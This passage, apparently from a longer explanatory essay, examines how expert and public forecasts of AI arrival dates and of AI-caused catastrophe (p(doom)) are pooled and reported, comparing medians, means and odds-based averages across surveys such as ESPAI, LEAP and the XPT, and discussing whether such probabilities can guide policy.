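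Most of this narrowing comes from using the median, since Adamczewski's other technical change, to the fitted curves, made little difference. FAOL answers cluster near 0% and near 100%. The median falls in the larger cluster, however many people are in the smaller one, so it can rise quickly once enough people have moved from the low cluster to the high one. The sceptics who remain near 0% still pull down the average, which is why the FAOL curve does not reach 80% until 2843.

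Adamczewski rates the median's effect on the numbers as high, but his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". He calls averaging probabilities a reasonable option and says he chose the median only because it gives the same result in both directions. The difference between 2047 and 2073 comes from combining the two questions and changing the pooling method, not from new evidence about AI. Either date can be a fair summary of the survey under the assumptions behind that date.

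### How much of the spread is disagreement

A wide pooled distribution can mean that forecasters disagree with one another or that each is unsure. The law of total variance separates the two. Suppose we choose a forecaster at random, with probability *w*ᵢ for forecaster *i*, and then draw a date *T* from that person's distribution. Let μᵢ and σᵢ² be that person's mean and variance, and μ the mean of the pool. The distance from the pooled mean has two parts:

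*T* − μ = (*T* − μᵢ) + (μᵢ − μ)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus twice their product. For any one forecaster, μᵢ − μ is fixed and *T* − μᵢ averages zero, so the product averages zero as well. What remains is

pooled variance = Σ *w*ᵢσᵢ² + Σ *w*ᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The first sum is the average uncertainty within forecasters, and the second is the disagreement between them. The fast and slow forecasters' variances are 1.33 and 8.33, which average 4.83. Their means are each 15 years from 2045, so disagreement adds 15², or 225. The total variance is about 230, and 98% of it comes from disagreement.

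If both forecasters instead hold the two-peaked belief themselves, the pooled distribution and its variance are the same, but none of the variance comes from disagreement. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the individual forecasts.

Murphy and colleagues made this calculation for LEAP. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, 51% of the variation was disagreement between experts and 49% was each expert's own uncertainty. One question asked what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The median expert said 18%, and the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. Disagreement between experts made up 47% of the variance on this question.

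Even if the experts had all agreed on the mean, about half of the variance would have remained. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on the tails that analysts fitted to each expert's three quantiles. Murphy and colleagues use a linear pool to show the full range of views, but warn that it may not be the most accurate way to combine forecasts.

A 2026 survey of economists and AI experts about AI's economic effects divided the variance further. It asked for forecasts both overall and assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, so its analysts could also measure how much depended on the speed of progress. For US economic growth in 2030, the variance broke down as follows:

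| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty within a scenario | 79% |
| Disagreement between people within a scenario | 16% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | under 1% |

Disagreement between people therefore accounted for about 16% of the total, much less than in LEAP. The figure varied by question, and was 52% for the question about the share of Americans in the labour force in 2050.

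The speed of AI progress explained at most about 5% of the variance in any of the survey's main outcomes, while the route explains 98% in the running example. One reason for the survey's low figure is that the experts did not expect rapid progress to change growth very much. Their median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% overall and 3.5% with rapid progress. People can disagree sharply about how soon powerful AI will arrive without a visible gap in their economic forecasts.

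### Why a narrow band does not show agreement

Charts of pooled forecasts often have a shaded band around the curve. On the ESPAI charts, the band is a 95% bootstrap confidence interval, which shows how much the average might have changed if the survey had happened to reach different people. A narrow band doesn't mean that the experts agree, though readers may take it that way. To calculate the interval, analysts draw a new sample of the same size from the actual respondents, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average. They do this many times, and the band covers the middle 95% of the results.

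That uncertainty shrinks as the number of respondents grows, even if their opinions are as far apart as possible. Suppose 1,714 people, the number who answered ESPAI's HLMI question, are split equally between the fast and slow routes. Asked how likely AI is to arrive by 2045, half say 100% and half say 0%. The average is 50%, with a 95% band from about 47.6% to 52.4%, which is far from everyone's answer. Having four times as many people would halve the width of the band without reducing the disagreement.

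Adamczewski found that a band containing 95% of the individual ESPAI curves would cover almost the whole chart, so he shades only the middle half of respondents. Within that half, the probability that all tasks or occupations will be automated ranges from 1% to 60% by 2048 and from 25% to 100% by 2103. Some of this spread comes from the different wordings of the question rather than from disagreement.

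### Why the medians of several categories may not add up

Medians cause another problem when a question has three or more possible answers, only one of which can be true. Suppose three forecasters give probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
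| Third forecaster | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Average | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

Each forecaster is confident that one of the three will happen, but the median for each is low. Medians can also add up to more than 100%. If the forecasts are 50/50/0, 50/0/50 and 0/50/50, every median is 50%, and the total is 150%. Averages always add up to 100%, because each person's answers do. Murphy and colleagues give this as their reason for reporting averages on LEAP's questions about scenarios, although they use medians elsewhere.

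The error is usually smaller with real data. In the 2026 economic survey, the experts' median probabilities were 30% for slow progress, 50% for moderate and 10% for rapid, which add up to 90%. An analyst could scale them up to 100%, but the missing ten points show that the three medians are not the forecast of a single, consistent "median expert".

LEAP's averages need care for a different reason. Its question asks what percentage of panelists will choose each scenario, so a forecaster who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" can give the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it. After a reader pointed out that the Forecasting Research Institute's report had misdescribed these answers, the institute revised the report and the announcement post, *Introducing LEAP*.

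Taking medians can produce the same error for dates as for scenarios. If three forecasters are each certain of a different decade, the median probability for every decade is 0%, although all three are sure that AI will arrive. Analysts can still use medians if they take the median cumulative probability at each date and subtract each result from the next, which gives probabilities for the decades that add up correctly. In this example, however, that method gives the middle forecaster's decade 100% and the other two decades 0%.

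## What a single probability of catastrophe leaves out

Many forecasters also give a probability, informally called p(doom), that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Unlike a mean date, this number can't correspond to an outcome the forecaster considers impossible, and for some decisions it is all anyone needs to know about the forecaster's belief.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss *L*, and a government can pay *C* for a measure that removes a fraction *r* of the risk. If a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at *p*, the measure lowers the expected loss by *r* × *p* × *L*, and is worth buying if this reduction exceeds *C*. The expected loss is the same whether the forecaster is sure that the risk is 10% or thinks it equally likely to be 1% or 19%. But the calculation assumes that the measure works equally well in every future.

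### When the risk depends on the route

Suppose the forecaster in the running example thinks AI would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe if it came by the fast route, because nobody would have time to prepare, and a 4% risk if it came by the slow one. The overall risk is ½ × 30% + ½ × 4% = 17%. That is the right figure for a bet on catastrophe, but neither route carries a 17% risk.

Suppose a precaution would halve the risk on either route, but has drawbacks the forecaster considers as bad as a 5% chance of catastrophe. Taking it now seems worthwhile because it lowers the overall risk by 8.5 percentage points, which is more than the 5 points its drawbacks count for. But it lowers the risk by 15 points on the fast route and only 2 on the slow route, where the drawbacks outweigh the benefit. If the government can wait until it knows the route and still act in time, it should take the precaution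 only on the fast route. The average net gain then rises from 3.5 points to 5.

The 17% figure also doesn't help in choosing between measures that work on different routes. Halving the fast-route risk lowers the total by 7.5 percentage points, while halving the slow-route risk lowers it by only 1.

The total also falls as the early years pass without AI. It is 17% at the start of 2028, 15% in 2029, 13% in 2030, 9% in 2031 and 4% in 2032. Someone who saw only these totals might think safety research was going well, although the forecaster still considers each route as dangerous as before.

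There is some evidence that people connect early arrival with danger. In February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees. Those who expected artificial general intelligence sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). The correlation is across different people, so it doesn't measure how much any one person's risk estimate depends on the arrival date.

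A low overall probability of catastrophe can also hide a high probability of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives. A forecaster who says 5% may think that advanced AI is certain to arrive and has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, or that it has a 10% chance of arriving and would then have a 50% chance of causing one. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters more than quadrupled their probability of extinction from AI when they assumed that advanced AI would arrive by 2070.

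*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the risk into four component probabilities and lists combinations that would reproduce well-known experts' figures. It presents these combinations only as rough guesses, since one can't tell from the experts' totals which components they had in mind.

### What counts as a catastrophe

People also use p(doom) for different events. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), it may cover human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for estimating it. The choice of definition can change the number greatly. XPT superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance to extinction from AI by 2100 and 2.13% to an AI catastrophe that might fall short of extinction. One person at the 2026 summit put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added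 that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

A single probability of catastrophe also leaves out the outcomes between disaster and success. The essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* describes p(doom) and an arrival date as the two numbers that summarise a common story, in which powerful AI leads either to everyone's death or to something close to utopia. Its author expects more gradual change and a future that is a compromise between many interests, and so puts most of the probability between those extremes. For someone with that view, even an accurate p(doom) could leave out most of what they expect.

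### How one survey gives both 5% and 16%

In the 2023 ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They used three versions of the question, and each respondent saw at most one.

| What would cause it | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
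| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

A journalist could truthfully report the first row as "researchers put the risk at 5%" or "researchers put the risk at 16%". The two figures differ because most people gave low answers and a minority gave very high ones. Five invented answers of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60% show the same pattern, with a median of 5% and a mean of 17.2%. The 60% answer alone contributes 12 of those 17.2 points. Combining the five answers by the geometric mean of their odds gives about 4.4%.

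| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% | 5% | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| Highest answer becomes 90% | 5% | 23.2% | 6.1% |
| Lowest answer becomes 0.0001% | 5% | 17.2% | 1.1% |

The median is the middle respondent's estimate. The mean suits a decision-maker who doesn't know which of the five respondents to trust, and the geometric mean of odds suits one who thinks the difference between 0.1% and 0.0001% is informative.

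The mean is usually the better starting point for calculating expected loss, because the possibility that a small group is right about a 60% risk greatly affects the result. But using the mean takes that group's answers at face value. Anyone who thinks people exaggerate large risks should give those answers less weight and say so, because quoting the median reduces their weight without explanation.

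Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is one form of it. Yet respondents gave higher answers to the narrower question in both 2022 and 2023. In 2023 the difference in means was about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference in medians is weaker evidence, because people tend to give round numbers and a small shift can move the median from 5% to 10%. Perhaps naming a cause made the danger easier to imagine.

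For a broader question, most respondents assumed that HLMI exists and divided 100% among several kinds of long-run effect. The category "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Because this category includes extinction, it should be at least as likely as extinction alone, especially for people told to assume HLMI. But its mean was much lower than the mean for extinction alone, a discrepancy that the medians don't show. The highest answers may have been lower here because respondents had to fit good and bad outcomes into the same 100%.

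### Whether forecasters belong to two camps

*The Economics of p(doom)* quotes estimates ranging from 0% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky), with Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%. Famous people with strong views are not a representative sample, but organised studies have also found large gaps between estimates.

The XPT brought together 169 people, some superforecasters and others experts on particular risks. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports their forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100. The median AI expert said 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. The medians differed by a factor of about eight, but the two groups' ranges overlapped.

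The Forecasting Research Institute then set up a smaller study with people who disagreed more strongly. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community suggested the concerned experts. For eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, argued and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

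The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10% at the start of the project and 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Participants had spent dozens of hours on the project and could summarise the other side's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in most economically important cognitive work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%.

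The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 and 2450. But they gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. A risk "by 2100" is a single point on a cumulative curve, as is a chance of arrival by 2100. Part of the gap between the groups' estimates of risk by 2100 probably comes from the choice of that cutoff. We can't tell how much, because the thousand-year question also covered a wider range of harms.

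Averaging the two groups' final medians gives about 10%, which is far from either median. Taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%, so the choice of method changes the answer sixfold.

The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the study can't show that forecasters in general form two camps. Field (2025) looked for camps in a broader group in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Of the 1,090 people Field emailed, mostly people who had published machine-learning papers, 111 replied and rated their agreement with nine statements. Those who thought that future AI would be a tool without its own goals also tended to think that humans could always turn it off and that others overstated the risks. A second set of answers, including the belief that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, also tended to occur together.

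Field calls these two worldviews "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". But the answers would also be correlated if researchers, instead of forming two groups, were spread along a line from unworried to very worried, with most near the middle. Forty-three percent agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, and the average answer was 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, and Field suggests that explaining those ideas would help. The adversarial collaboration gives some reason to doubt this, since its sceptics learned the arguments and barely changed their minds. People who are already worried may also be more likely to study the subject.

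Grace and colleagues' data fit a spread of mixed views better than two camps. In the broader ESPAI question, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, almost half gave extremely bad ones at least a 5% chance. Some public arguments about AI risk do have two camps, but the evidence that most researchers belong to one of them is weak.

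### Who gets asked

Differences between samples can be much larger than the difference between a mean and a median.

| Group | How people came to take part | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI researchers, 2023 | Authors at six AI venues; 15% replied | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Strong records in earlier forecasting | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
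| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Expertise in AI | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Invited leaders in AI safety and related fields | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | Chose to attend a talk on AI extinction | Extinction or disempowerment if AI development is largely unimpeded | 40–60% |

The summit figures come from the 59 attendees who let the organisers share their answers. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34%. Most were below 50%, but nine people gave 70% or more. People who think AI is safe rarely become leaders in AI safety, and one critic of the survey objected that the organisers had invited people who largely shared an outlook. The result helps show what that community believes, but it doesn't represent the views of AI experts in general.

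*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the source of the Harvard figures. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk and answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after.

The median answer moved from the 40–60% bin to the 60–80% bin. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the middle of each bin, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A headline about the median would suggest that the audience had become 20 points more worried, when the average rise was about six points. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Newcomers' answers moved the most, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered their answers and none raised them.

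The bins also hide differences at the low end. The lowest bin is "under 5%", and the median expert and median superforecaster in the XPT would both have chosen it.

### Percentages and odds

The largest wording effect comes from a survey of 912 college graduates that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT. When they answered in percentages, their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

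The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which had more effect. Percentages may lead people to choose a number between 1 and 99, so that "very unlikely" becomes 1% or 2%. A list of rare events may lower their answers, because even 1 in 1,000 looks large beside the odds of being killed by lightning. Neither answer is clearly the public's real belief, since most people probably have no settled probability for extinction and produce one to fit the question.

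*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) cited this result as proof that wording can bias LEAP's forecasts too. LEAP co-author Connacher Murphy replied that it shows a problem with measuring very low probabilities, which should not be confused with wording effects in general. Murphy's distinction seems right for questions with answers near 50%, but p(doom) is often low.

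The follow-up did not test AI researchers, who may be harder to sway. Grace and colleagues point out that ESPAI respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, so they doubt that a list of rare events would drastically lower those answers. If the list lowered only the answers that were already small, the mean would barely change, but the median and the geometric mean of odds could fall sharply.

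### Whether uncertain steps make most worlds safe

Some forecasters estimate the risk by breaking it into steps and multiplying their probabilities. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay posted under the name Froolow, Bates argues that this method misleads people who use one number for each step. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk how likely each of six steps to catastrophe was, such as AI being hard to align with human aims or a misaligned system being able to gain enough power to disempower humanity. A computer then simulated 5,000 possible worlds. For each world, it picked one person's answer to each step at random and multiplied the six.

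In about half of these worlds the risk was below 3%, and in about 5% of them it was at least 50%. The geometric mean of odds across all the worlds was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% when Bates ignored the uncertainty about each step. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

A smaller example shows why. Suppose catastrophe requires three steps, and each independently has either a 10% or a 90% chance, with equal odds.

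| Steps with a 90% chance | Share of worlds | Risk in those worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| Two | 37.5% | 8.1% |
| One | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| None | 12.5% | 0.1% |

One low probability makes the whole product small, and a high one can't make up for it, because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged. Half of the worlds therefore have a risk below 1%. But the average risk is 12.5%, the product of the three steps' average probabilities (50% × 50% × 50%). Uncertainty about independent steps spreads out the risk without lowering its mean.

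The main objection in the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* was about which average to use. The arithmetic mean of Bates's simulated worlds is 9.65%, and one commenter argued that this is the figure to bet on. Suppose the chance of some event is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and a bet pays $80 if it happens and costs $20 if it doesn't. The mean is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, and anyone who used it would turn down a good bet. Bates replied that the choice of average was a side issue and that the real mistake was relying on any single summary.

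Picking each step's probability from a different person also creates combinations that nobody believes. Suppose that in the three-step example half the respondents answer 90% to every step and half answer 10%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 72.9% or 0.1%, with a mean of 36.5%. Mixing answers at random lowers the mean to 12.5%, and three-quarters of the resulting combinations match no respondent's view. Field's correlations suggest that people worried about one step are often worried about others. Some of Bates's respondents also said that their beliefs about a step had two peaks, but they had no way to report this in the survey.

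The result also depends on describing catastrophe as the outcome that needs many things to happen. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration summarised its position as the reverse, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. If survival needs three steps with the same uncertain chances, the table reverses, and seven worlds in eight have a risk of at least 91.9%. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) makes a related point about models built from layers of protection. For someone with no reason to favour either result at each layer, Grossi argues, the relationship between the layers makes doom more likely than it first appears.

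Bates is still right that the spread can matter. If a government would act differently at 1% and at 50%, it should want to know which is closer to the truth, and Bates found that the step about AI gaining enough power was the most useful to investigate. But a spread of risks is useful only if it separates things that the decision-maker could learn or can't control. A commenter illustrated this with a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball from an urn. We can describe it as an even chance of a 9.9% or a 10.1% risk, an even chance of a 1% or a 19% risk, or a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and otherwise a 0.1% risk. Each description is correct for some set of urns, but we can't use any of them to decide what to do until we know whether we can change the choice of urn or only the draw. The division into fast and slow routes is useful because we will learn over time which one we are on.

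### Whether governments should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They argue that governments must justify burdensome restrictions to the people they affect, and that a forecaster can defend a probability in only three ways.

One way to justify a probability of catastrophe is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. But animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are weak evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the risk from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, but nobody has a comparable model of AI development and its regulation. The remaining way is to point to the forecaster's record.

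Narayanan and Kapoor argue that you can't tell from a forecaster's record whether they exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

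These numbers depend on the mix of questions, since the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent rare events and none happens, we have good reason to suspect they are exaggerating, because that would happen only 5% of the time if the forecasts were right. Organisers could therefore test people on rare events. But we still wouldn't know whether skill at forecasting floods and plane crashes carries over to AI, so the lack of similar cases is the stronger part of the argument.

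They also suspect that published figures are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the AI safety community. They add that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates has a reason to report the high end, because the logarithmic score punishes underestimates severely. However, they acknowledge in a note that a proper score rewards reporting the mean of the range, which may be well above its median. Reporting the mean does not distort the estimate if its purpose is to calculate an expected loss.

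Narayanan and Kapoor trust superforecasters more than AI experts, if they trust anyone, but later evidence gives only limited support for that preference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It found that the superforecasters, who were more sceptical about extinction, were about as accurate overall as the experts. Accuracy on those questions doesn't establish which group is right about extinction.

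*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends using probabilities in policy. Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, argues that they let the public hold forecasters to account and that they complement scenario planning. The accountability argument is strong for milestones that people can check, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to use, but weak for extinction. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), from the podcast Doom Debates, accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. They accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, but argue that nobody has good grounds for estimates of extinction risk.

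A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a harder objection, that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why governments shouldn't also insist on policies that help if the risk is high. A government can't avoid this choice by refusing to name a probability, because if it does nothing, it is acting as if the risk were too small to justify intervening.

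Another reader noted that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which p(doom) does not measure. If everyone expects engineers to divert a dangerous asteroid, the probability of impact is close to zero, but cancelling the mission for that reason would be a mistake. For asteroids, we can estimate the risk without any human response. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their products controllable in order to sell them. As a rough substitute, Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume that development goes largely unimpeded. A survey could measure how much respondents expect a particular restriction to help by giving half of them this instruction and asking the other half to assume the restriction.

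## How surveys and forecasters have reported their dates

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report one of the larger early surveys of AI timelines. In 2012 and 2013 they asked about 550 people when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The 170 replies came from people at AI conferences, members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and some of the most cited authors in the field. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this. For each, they could enter any year from 2012 to 5000, or tick "never" if they thought the chance would never get that high.

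| Chance that such machines exist | Median year | Mean year | People who ticked "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 2 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 7 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 28 |

The median answer for the 50% year is 2040, and the mean is 2081. Respondents could not choose a year before 2012, but some chose very distant years, which pull the mean later. Changing one answer from 2040 to 5000 would raise the mean by about 18 years and hardly affect the median. The median is therefore the better guide to a typical respondent, and the paper's abstract uses it.

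The abstract gives the date for even odds as "around 2040-2050", probably because the groups surveyed had different medians. The median was 2040 among people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence, who gave 72 of the 170 replies, and 2048 or 2050 in the other three groups. A different mix of groups could have changed the overall median even if each person's answer stayed the same.

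Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This has little effect on the date for a 50% chance, but one respondent in six answered "never" for a 90% chance. If we count those answers as later than any year, the median respondent falls at about the 60th percentile of the people who gave a year, so the 90% date is probably later than 2075. The abstract also omits that the question told people to assume science would continue without major disruption.

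In an older poll, taken at a 2006 conference on AI's first 50 years, 123 people chose the earliest period in which they thought machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 19% chose a period within 50 years, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never". Nobody can reduce those answers to one date, but they also don't show how sure each person was.

### How 2047 became the headline

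ESPAI reached a much larger audience. According to AI Impacts, the paper on its first round, held in 2016, was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. Grace and colleagues present each milestone as a pooled curve, but people usually repeat the year in which the curve reaches 50%. For HLMI in the 2023 survey, that year is 2047, although the curve reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% only in 2110.

Writers also repeat the HLMI date far more often than the much later FAOL date. Adamczewski checked papers that cite the survey and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

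Adamczewski worries that reporting the two dates separately lets people choose the one that fits their views. Three of the six papers that gave only the HLMI date have catastrophic or existential risk in their titles, and an early date makes such risks seem more urgent. But seven papers are too few to show a motive, and a writer might prefer HLMI because more than twice as many researchers answered that question. Either way, someone who read only these papers would rarely learn of the later date.

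AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Its FAQ on the survey's methods, which compares the survey with a 2025 study, still lists the 2024 results as "coming soon". In the FAQ, AI Impacts also asks readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates, and suggests they are more useful for prompting further analysis than as exact numbers to act on.

### An AGI date with a condition attached

LEAP asked a two-part question about AGI in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, and the quartiles were 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

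The Forecasting Research Institute states the condition correctly in its text, but the heading above gives a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050". A reader could easily take this to mean a 50% chance by 2050, though multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives a lower figure.

| By the end of | Chance, assuming agreement before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
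| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, or in the late 2050s if it rises at a constant rate between those years. Dropping the condition therefore makes the forecast look seven or eight years earlier.

This calculation is approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of answers to two separate questions. Suppose three experts answer 60% and 2040, 80% and 2070, and 100% and 2050. The medians are 80% and 2050, although none of the experts gave that pair of answers. An analyst with the individual replies could combine each person's two answers before pooling them.

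The other 20% covers AGI never arriving, AGI arriving after 2100, and AGI arriving earlier without convincing most of the panel. The panel has to judge whether, in every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial system can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same post instead describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so someone who quoted the footnote would attach 2050 to a different event.

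According to another heading in the post, experts "predict" AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening in 2030 or earlier. An equally accurate heading would be that experts see an even chance of it taking longer.

The post reports answers to a question about AI's importance in 2040 more fully. The panel used Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave the most probability, 35%, to level 8, a "technology of the century" such as electricity. They gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Among experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the share who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%, while the average expected level rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. Reporting only the first change would have made the shift in opinion look larger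 than reporting only the second.

### How a share of the panel became a probability

LEAP made a more serious mistake with its three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. It originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the "rapid" scenario. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose that scenario in 2030. Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and the blogger titotal raised it with the institute, which corrected the wording in November 2025.

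These questions can have very different answers. In the following invented example, two forecasters disagree about AI but predict the same share of the panel.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 10% | 30% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it is | 95% | 65% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | 15% | 5% |
| Average predicted share | 23% | 23% |

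The first forecaster's figure is 10% × 95% + 90% × 15% = 23%, and the second's is 30% × 65% + 70% × 5% = 23%. The second thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as the first does, but they give the same answer to LEAP's question.

The first forecaster expects either 95% or 15% of the panel to choose "rapid", and the second expects either 65% or 5%. Both answer 23% because LEAP grades this question by squared error, which rewards the mean. Under absolute error, the first would do best to answer 15% and the second 5%. Like the 2045 in the running example, 23% is an average that falls between the outcomes each forecaster considers possible.

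A footnote in the original report described the question in another way, as the probability that the panel would choose "rapid". titotal shows how this differs from the chance of rapid progress. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks the panel will recognise it 90% of the time, but will choose "rapid" 20% of the time when progress is slower. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 23% × 90% + 77% × 20%, or about 36%.

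Correcting the report could not establish what respondents had meant. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and did not repeat at the end what respondents were supposed to estimate. One superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. If others gave their own probability of rapid progress, the average mixes answers to different questions, and the report's original wording may have described some of those answers correctly.

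Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute defended asking about the panel's votes because researchers can check them in 2030, whereas they may never agree on whether progress was rapid. The question also separates a stubborn forecaster's own view from what they expect other experts to conclude. Karger added that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings because several pieces of evidence supported each one. titotal accepted much of this and noted that the error affected one question of 18. But that question was one of only a few about AI progress in general, and the announcement post cited it twice.

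Bouchard raised another problem, which the institute also accepted. Panelists must choose the scenario that best matches events, so a vote for "rapid" does not mean that everything in that scenario has happened. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expects less than that still has to choose "slow", because it is the closest of the three.

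### A benchmark date without its caveats

In February 2026, the institute published a summary of another LEAP survey, in which respondents predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median answers were 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. In the summary, the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group.

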